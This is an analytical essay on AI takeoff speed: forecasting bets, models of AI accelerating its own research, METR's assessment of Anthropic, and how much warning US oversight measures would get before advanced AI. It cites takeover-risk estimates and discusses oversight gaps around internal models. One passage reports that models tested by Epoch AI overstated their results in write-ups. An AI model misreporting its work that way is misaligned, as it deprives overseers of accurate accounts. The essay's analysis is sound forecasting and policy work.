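A few months later the two did find something to bet on. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won.

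The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two, because he had given it about twice the probability. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be the better forecaster should now put about 67% on Yudkowsky. If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, and the same reader would have moved from 50% to 52% on Christiano. Overcoming a strong prior opinion would take several such results.

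The bet also tested how soon AI would reach gold level, not whether it would get there by a jump. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system scored one point below the gold threshold, so a slightly worse version did come first. Christiano's 8% was almost the same as the 8.6% that experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which suggests that his underestimate of AI's mathematical ability was a common one, not peculiar to people who expect gradual progress.

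Later progress in mathematics is more informative than the bet. AI matched the best high-school students in July 2025, and 16 months later a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That is faster than most believers in gradual progress would have guessed, but far slower than the hours or days Yudkowsky thought possible.

### World output as a test

Christiano made his view precise by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He also predicted that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At the current rate of about 3% a year, doubling takes around 25 years.

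AI Impacts checked estimates of past world output to see whether each doubling had followed an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC. Estimates for such remote periods are partly guesswork, so this is weak evidence that growth can speed up more abruptly than that.

If AI transforms the economy soon, the growth record to late 2026 leaves little time for a four-year doubling of output. The table shows the growth needed after 2026 for Christiano's prediction to come true, assuming that output grew by 3% a year from 2024 through 2026.

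| First year in which output doubles | Last four-year period before it | Growth needed in each year from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2024–2027 | 83% |
| 2029 | 2025–2028 | 37% |
| 2030 | 2026–2029 | 25% |
| 2031 | 2027–2030 | 19% |

If advanced AI arrived in 2027 and output doubled during 2028, the prediction would almost certainly fail, since it would hold only if the world economy grew by 83% in 2027. In 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would follow if AI transformed everything as early as 2025. Christiano replied that some of his assumptions would have failed and that he wouldn't have much confidence in the prediction.

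The prediction could still come true after AI arrived in 2027 if the time needed to build factories, get permits and adopt the technology delayed the first one-year doubling of output until 2031 or later. But then AI would have been better than top experts for about three years before the four-year doubling was complete. Christiano proposed output as an indicator of AI's wider effects, including military ones, and in this case output would rise too late to serve as a warning.

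Output also measures technology poorly when progress is uneven. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI can make cheaper and half on things it can't, and always buy the two in equal amounts. If the first kind becomes ten times cheaper, the same income buys 1.8 times as much, and if it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, 2.0 times as much. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do adds only about a tenth to measured output, because the things AI can't make cheaper now take nearly all the money.

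A four-year doubling would therefore be good evidence for Christiano's view, but its absence could be due to a sudden jump, slow adoption or AI that is less capable than people think.

### A one-in-three chance within a year

In November 2026 Christiano gave a much more urgent forecast in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if developers do not slow down. Patel's introduction describes this as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano spoke of systems much better than people at almost everything, a higher bar than advanced AI. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen.

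The forecast concerns what AI could do. Christiano separately estimated what it would do, putting the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if companies went ahead at full speed. Dividing 10% by one third would not give the chance that superintelligence takes over, because only the 10% allows for a slowdown.

According to Constantin, he had changed his mind because of the hundreds of mathematical results that AI produced in about a month and METR's finding about the pace of progress at Anthropic. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) describes a lecture in Toronto in which he asked what would happen if machine learning had a surge like the one in mathematics. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, but it also attracts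 much more money and attention. The comparison with mathematics is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish the one-in-three estimate, which remains his personal judgment.

Christiano's route to superintelligence contains no missing component or sudden jump, so this is not a conversion to Yudkowsky's side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI development itself, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of work that goes into it. He described the same process to Yudkowsky in 2021, when he said that AI would at some point double the speed of the whole field, perhaps double it again six months later, and then again three months after that.

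If each interval is half as long as the one before, progress stays continuous but becomes extremely fast. In this illustration AI has just doubled the speed of research.

| Speed of research, compared with the old pace | How long it lasts | Progress made, in years at the old pace | Total time passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 1 | 6 months |
| 4 times | 3 months | 1 | 9 months |
| 8 times | 6 weeks | 1 | 10½ months |
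| 16 times | 3 weeks | 1 | 11¼ months |

The field makes four years of progress in under a year without skipping any level of ability. It is then only about three years ahead of its old trend, so AI Impacts would not count this as even a moderate discontinuity. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no gaps but is very steep. The post describes researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

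Continuity does not make the shrinking intervals likely. They would stop shrinking if experiments had to wait for chips, or if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave around a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

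Christiano's claim about continuity could therefore be right even if his prediction about output fails. If superintelligence arrived by November 2027 and transformed the economy within a year or two, there would have been a weaker system before every stronger one, but no four-year doubling of output. People could have studied each weaker system, though perhaps for only a few weeks. In the illustration, an official who reviewed AI every six months would find one year's worth of progress at the first review and more than three further years' worth at the second.

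## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

Christiano's fast but continuous path requires each doubling of research speed to come sooner than the last. That may not happen, because improvements tend to get harder to find. In fields from agriculture to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI research could still accelerate in this way if AI supplies the extra researchers.

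### A model of the feedback loop

Let *A* be the level of a company's software, meaning how much AI ability it gets from a given amount of computing power. If *A* doubles, the company can train an equally good model with half the training compute. In a standard economic model of research, the yearly percentage growth of *A* is proportional to

L^λ × A^(−β)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

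While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI does all the research, *L* might instead grow in step with *A*, for instance because software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Growth would then be proportional to A^(λ−β), so it would speed up if λ is larger than β and slow down if β is larger.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 15% more time than the last. In the table below, the first doubling takes six months.

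| | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.4 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| β = 0.6 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| β = 0.8 | 6 months | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

The top and bottom rows are hard to tell apart early on, since the first two doublings take 11 months in the top row and 13 in the bottom. By the tenth doubling, progress is twelve times as fast in the top row as in the bottom. The formula then gives infinitely many further doublings in the top row within the following year, so something the model leaves out must eventually stop the acceleration.

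Forecasters usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. If software has grown at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that both have tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down. But they also list estimates of software progress from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would put the ratio between 0.8 and 2.1 for the same growth in effort.

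In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the ratio in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

### Experiments, long training runs and other limits

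AI researchers need computing power, which forecasters call *experiment compute*, to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. More labour may achieve little without more experiment compute.

One common assumption is that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. Ten times as much labour with the same chips then gives 3.2 times as much effort. If AI labour grows in step with *A* but experiment compute stays fixed, the exponent on labour is half of λ, or 0.3 in the example. That is below the example's β of 0.4, so each doubling takes 7% more time than the one before, instead of 13% less. The historical estimates of the ratio come from years when companies were adding both people and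 chips, so they may overstate what AI labour could do alone.

The limit is stricter if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, because extra researchers would then add nothing once all the chips were busy. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used company data to estimate how easily labour can replace experiment compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Much depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full size, but researchers already extrapolate from small models in some cases and might learn to do it better.

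Some steps also take a long time no matter how many researchers there are. A large training run can last three months or more. Companies can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model after pre-training, but nobody knows how much improvement that can bring.

AI might also improve only some parts of the process. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls only to 50.5% of what it was. Other steps can improve only up to a limit. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI is likely to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

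### From early models to a measurable test

Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to quantify the whole process. It tied the share of jobs that AI could do to effective compute, and assumed that AI would speed up research on both chips and software. Its estimate that AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in roughly three years is now mainly of historical interest. The 20% starting point is hard to observe because it depends on what AI could do, not on what employers use it for. Companies have also begun to publish figures on their own use of AI, so forecasters can study how AI speeds up AI research without first modelling the whole economy.

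Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that a company could apply to its own models. They ask how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must add to research productivity before progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. The index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72, so software that is about 15% better adds one point. With a ratio of 1, a lasting 15% increase in research effort eventually produces software that is 15% better. So if each new point makes research 15% more productive, that increase is enough to produce the next point, and the process sustains itself.

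Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point in a model's score has raised engineers' productivity by no more than 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In April 2026 Anthropic published a survey in which its staff said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain. They also think the gain per point is rising, so the loop in which AI speeds up AI research could become self-sustaining soon.

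### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic supplied much better data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, examined the company's records and held about fifteen interviews from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them test scores for internal models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free to analyse the data.

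METR's access was limited. Park (2026), in *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*, a detailed Korean summary, says that METR had to request each item separately and that Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

METR defines acceleration as the ratio of two growth rates. Anthropic's models improved by 15 points a year until October 2025 and by 29 points a year afterwards on the company's version of the capability index, a ratio of 1.9. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

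Internal models were important to the result. METR dated each one from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise the old rate. A lasting change of pace looks more likely when the newer internal models are included.

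The ratio drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison unfair. Most of the METR team settled on a pace about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025 for clearly specified tasks. They said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them, and they were less sure that vaguer tasks had seen the same gain.

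A faster pace may have causes other than AI, so METR compares the current growth rate with the rate Anthropic would have now if it could not use AI. Suppose a quantity used to double every year and now grows ninefold a year, but would grow threefold without AI. Its growth rate is 3.2 times what it used to be (log 9 ÷ log 2), but only twice what it would be without AI (log 9 ÷ log 3). Nobody can observe what the rate would be without AI, so it has to be a guess.

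METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic employees disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

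Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The public version is a summary, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers have to depend on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Readers can weigh the published uncertainties in the measured ratio of 1.9 for themselves, but the 80% is the opinion of a few well-informed people.

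Anthropic's public statements were also more reassuring than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold in July.

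### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates the gain in three steps.

Cotra starts from the premise that capabilities depend on both training compute and software. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If the rate of progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, software has to supply three halves of the old rate of progress instead of one half, so it must improve three times as fast. If software used to supply two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because METR's figures for the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

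Next she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. If experiment compute stays fixed, effective labour must then rise fourfold to double software progress and ninefold to triple it, which is the square of the factor in each case.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate. AI must therefore keep adding labour just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra thinks the gain might be about tenfold after several months, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

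A tenfold gain of this kind is more valuable than having ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the same idea *serial labour acceleration*. The acceleration is fourfold if the company would be equally happy keeping its AI or giving it up in exchange for technical employees who could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour.

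In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster in October. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. People may remember the tasks where AI helped most, and a faster programmer may still have to wait for a training run. Anthropic's engineers were also adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

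Even a tenfold gain would not show that the loop sustains itself. If a point on Anthropic's index is roughly equal to one on Epoch's, a tenfold gain spread over a year's 29 points is about 8% per point, well short of 15%. If the whole gain came in the second half of the year, the rate is about 17% per point. But the 15% test applies to all research effort, and on Cotra's assumption a tenfold gain in labour increases that effort only 3.2-fold. This lowers the 17% to about 8%. The measured speed-up could therefore depend partly on Anthropic continuing to add staff and chips.

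### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project responded to METR's findings within a week, putting the speed-up due to AI at a factor of 1.7. A simple calculation gives the same figure. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7. The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

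| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research gains per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

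The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since they all use recent figures from Anthropic. The first three methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The dates could also be too early, because staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The full model gives a date later than February when it also has to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

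All the forecasters now expect the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo previously had the earliest forecast, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Under the group's most aggressive model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance, so either the model or the measurement could be wrong. If a forecaster starts at 4% and thinks an assessment like METR's would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, the report should raise the forecaster's estimate to 25%. If false reports happen only 1% of the time, it should rise to 77%. Anyone who accepts the 1.7 as fact must either have had little faith in the old model or think METR was very unlikely to be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed their model and looked for the assumptions that had made its forecast too slow.

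Other specialists were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 alongside its model Claude Opus 5.5.

### Whether experiment compute explains the speed-up

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he soon became less comfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that faster growth in experiment compute may explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not experiment compute. Using a model of Greenblatt's, he calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

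He also thinks Anthropic almost certainly did increase experiment compute, because a sensible company gives researchers more chips when AI lets them try more ideas. On Cotra's assumptions, this would greatly reduce the gain in labour needed to explain METR's result, since tripling software progress takes nine times the labour if experiment compute stays on trend but only 4.5 times if it is twice the trend level. METR's contract had included a check of how Anthropic divides its computing power, which might have helped to show whether experiment compute rose, but Park reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

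If AI made the extra chips worth using, some of their effect should arguably be credited to AI. The distinction between AI's effect and that of the extra chips still matters for a forecast, because a company can double its experiment compute once by moving chips from other work but has to buy chips to keep doubling it.

Tadepalli's other main objection is to the size of the labour gain. If AI made every researcher seven times faster, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. The figure is so high because extra people are worth less than extra speed. If a sevenfold gain in speed is worth 49 times as many people, a company with the AI could do as much research with one researcher in 49 as it could with all of them and no AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept that trade.

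OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speedup of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect because OpenAI's question measured the gain over an older model rather than over no AI, and the two companies use different models. Even so, these trade-offs are probably better evidence than polls asking employees how many times faster AI makes them, because an employee who casually reports being twelve times faster may hesitate to say that the team could do without nearly everyone in it.

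Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between Tadepalli's and the AI Futures Project's. He thinks METR's findings strongly suggest that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderately raise the chance that progress would then keep accelerating. He was surprised by how much useful research labour a modest rise in the capability index had produced. He also argues that progress could not have doubled if a lack of experiment compute were already a severe limit, although it could become one later. That argument assumes that growth in labour sped up but growth in computing power did not. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also grew faster, the argument is much weaker.

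Davidson adds that full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster even without a self-sustaining loop, and he doesn't think society can handle that pace.

### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli also objects to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The AI Futures Project treats this as one more research milestone, which faster research will reach sooner. People who expect advanced AI much later usually dispute this, because they think AI will need data from fields where collecting it is slow or expensive. METR studied only AI research, so its findings shouldn't change their minds.

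Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires only narrow abilities. AI could become extremely good at mathematics, programming and making training more efficient while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. But like Patel, they think a narrow system might find better learning methods, and its broad abilities could then catch up quickly.

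Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 only about a 20% chance. He and others have argued that a lack of good data could hold AI back. His forecast and the AI Futures Project's could both be consistent with METR's findings if AI automates its own research in 2027 and then takes years to learn to do other work.

### Evidence from other developers

If AI were speeding up research as much as METR's findings suggest, other leading companies should see some of the same effect. But in October 2026 Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind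 attributed to more computing power and greater investment.

On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or he may have been promoting his products. Both statements could also be true. Ideas get harder to find, so a lab needs ever more research labour to stay on its old trend. AI could be a major factor by supplying most of that extra labour, without pushing progress above the trend.

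Tadepalli sees DeepMind's recent success as evidence against AI greatly speeding up AI research. DeepMind's new models have largely caught up with the public models from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though those companies were thought to have better internal models helping their researchers. If that help sped up research a lot, OpenAI and Anthropic should have pulled further ahead. His argument is weaker if DeepMind caught up by spending more, since extra chips and staff can make up for less help from AI.

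*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a direct test of whether AI can do the inventive part of AI research. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models came closer, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully match it.

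This result is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. The researcher who told METR about trying far more ideas was describing AI's help with carrying out experiments, and people can still choose which ones to run. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, which leaves people closely involved in about three quarters of it. A company could use models that fail Epoch's test to get several times more done in this way, but not to replace its best researchers.

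## Working out how many months of notice a forecast leaves

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, it is at most thirteen months away. People outside the company that builds it have less time, because they need to find out what is happening, believe it and get a measure into force. A planner can estimate these delays and subtract them from the thirteen months.

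### Subtracting the delays

The calculation starts with the time between the first measurable sign of a capability and the capability's arrival. The planner then subtracts the time it takes for someone to measure the sign, for outsiders to learn the result, for decision-makers to believe it, and for a response to take effect. The remainder is the margin, and if it is negative, the response comes too late.

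Anthropic's faster progress can serve as the sign. Its models began to improve about twice as fast in October 2025. By August 2026, a private company report included an indicator implying nearly the same speedup. Outsiders learned of the change when METR published its assessment in early November, and the AI Futures Project accepted it within a week.

The measure in this example is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the US House of Representatives. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, but that most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those provisions would take effect in July 2028. The table uses December 2027 as the assumed arrival date of advanced AI.

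| Step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From the first measurable sign to advanced AI | October 2025 to December 2027 | 26 |
| Until somebody measures the sign | October 2025 to August 2026 | −10 |
| Until outsiders learn the result | August to November 2026 | −3 |
| Until forecasters believe it | November 2026 | 0 |
| Until the law takes effect | November 2026 to July 2028 | −20 |
| Margin | | −7 |

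The law comes seven months late. Passing and implementing it takes 20 of the 33 months subtracted, so doing that faster would help more than better measurement. Even if Anthropic had published the August indicator at once and Congress had acted three months sooner as a result, the law would still have come four months late. Nobody could have saved all of the ten months before August, because it takes several new models to detect a change of pace.

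### The chance that a measure is in time

The margin depends on when advanced AI arrives, which nobody knows, so a planner needs the probability that the measure will be in force by then. The average margin can be misleading. If advanced AI has an even chance of arriving six months before a law takes effect and an even chance of arriving ten years after, the average margin is 57 months, yet the law has a 50% chance of being late.

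Lifland and colleagues give advanced AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A law that starts in July 2028 would be too late if that happened, so it has at most a 65% chance of being in time using their lowest figure, and at most a 35% chance using their highest.

Their range doesn't cover the first half of 2028. One way to fill the gap is to assume a constant monthly chance of arrival from January 2027. A 65% chance that no such AI arrives within 12 months becomes 0.65^1.5, or 52%, over 18 months, and a 35% chance becomes 21%.

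Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. On his forecast, the law has at least an 80% chance of being in time. If the chance of an explosion is the same each month, that figure rises to 0.8^0.75, or 85%. The table also shows the effect of a shorter delay.

| Main provisions start | 35% chance before 2028 | 65% chance before 2028 | Erdil's 20% before 2029 |
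|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 81% | 59% | 95% |
| January 2028 | 65% | 35% | 89% |
| July 2028 | 52% | 21% | 85% |

Only the 65% and 35% for January 2028 come directly from a published forecast. The monthly chance seems likely to rise as AI improves. If it does, the AI Futures figures are too low for July 2027 and too high for July 2028, and all of Erdil's are too low, because his forecast gives only the total chance up to the end of 2028.

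The columns also describe different events. Lifland and colleagues count AI that reaches this level by any route, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Erdil's figure leaves out AI that gets there by steadier progress, so his chance of advanced AI before 2029 could be somewhat above 20%. In the conversation itself, which Patel published, Erdil gave 10–20% over three years for a feedback loop that runs on a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo's answer to the same question, more than 50%, is easier to compare with Erdil's 20%. Using Kokotajlo's answer, the law would have less than a 59% chance of being in time, compared with 85% using Erdil's.

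The law may also need to be in force before a superhuman AI researcher exists, rather than just before advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues note that officials could use the draft's limits to ban fully automated AI research, which would require meeting that deadline. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, the law has less than an even chance of doing so, even without counting the first half of 2028.

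A late law could still be useful if takeoff is slow. Cotra describes a fast takeoff in which AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of automating AI research, while physical technology hardly changes until the end. In the slow version, AI has to automate factories and chip production too, so people see physical changes before AI can do all of a scientist's intellectual work. The transformation that follows takes years, so being seven months late would matter much less.

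### How long a law takes

January 2027 is an optimistic date for passing any of these bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted three AI bills in the Senate, including a proposed ban on superintelligence, and found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

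A planner can include this uncertainty by giving each possible date for the law a probability and multiplying it by the chance that advanced AI arrives later. Suppose the law has a 10% chance of passing in January 2027 and a 30% chance of passing in January 2028, and otherwise comes too late to matter. Passing it in 2028 would bring it into force in July 2029. With the 35% forecast, the chance that it is in time is

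0.1 × 52% + 0.3 × 34% = 15%

With the 65% forecast, it is 4%. The invented chances of passage now matter as much as the AI forecast, although forecasters have spent far more effort predicting when AI will arrive than how fast Congress will act.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the two dates are unrelated. They probably aren't, because alarming progress in AI could make politicians act sooner. The law would then tend to come early when it is most needed, and the calculation would be too pessimistic. In a sudden takeoff, though, politicians would have no time to react.

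Some measures need much less time. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. But if the provision for evaluators inside the companies is among those that start after 18 months, the Secretary would have the power to stop a dangerous model well before the evaluators were there to report one.

The White House can act faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force on superintelligence has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A deadline of weeks suits fast AI progress better than one of 18 months, but a later administration can drop such a demand more easily than repeal a law.

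### Models that outsiders cannot see

Staff at AI companies use new models before customers do, so outsiders measure an older state of the art. In METR's study of Anthropic, the lasting change of pace was much clearer in the internal models than in the public ones. This result shows that the delay between internal use and public release matters, but not how many months it lasts, which probably varies from model to model.

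The effect of a given gap is easier to calculate. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model six months ahead has a horizon 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times as long. When the best public model can do tasks that take a person 40 hours, the best internal model can do tasks that take about 127 hours, or three quarters of a working month. Unless the company reports a sign, outsiders also have to wait six months longer to measure it.

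The same six-month gap hides more progress when research is faster. In the earlier illustration of a fast but continuous takeoff, AI research makes as much progress in 11¼ months as it would have made in four years at the old pace. At the end of that time, people who see only six-month-old models would be unaware of more than three of those four years of progress.

Competition for customers gives companies a reason to release models soon after building them. A company that gains more from using its best model for research than from selling it has a reason to hold it back, and government reviews can also delay a release.

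### What governments see before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order created the structure a workable system would need but failed to make it mandatory. The framework depends on developers choosing to hand over their models, and Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* describes doubts about what they would get in return.

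The 30 days count back from release, so officials learn little about what a company does with a model before then. If staff use a model for six months before release, officials first see it after five months of use. If the company keeps the model for its own research and never releases it, a rule tied to release gives officials no notice. The SAFE AI Act would address this by having evaluators test models before companies deploy them internally.

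The government soon went beyond voluntary access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls what followed a licensing system in all but name, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By the end of the month, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry wished for regulation like that of the Biden years.

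VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows their release. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It is unclear from the article why the administration keeps this quiet.

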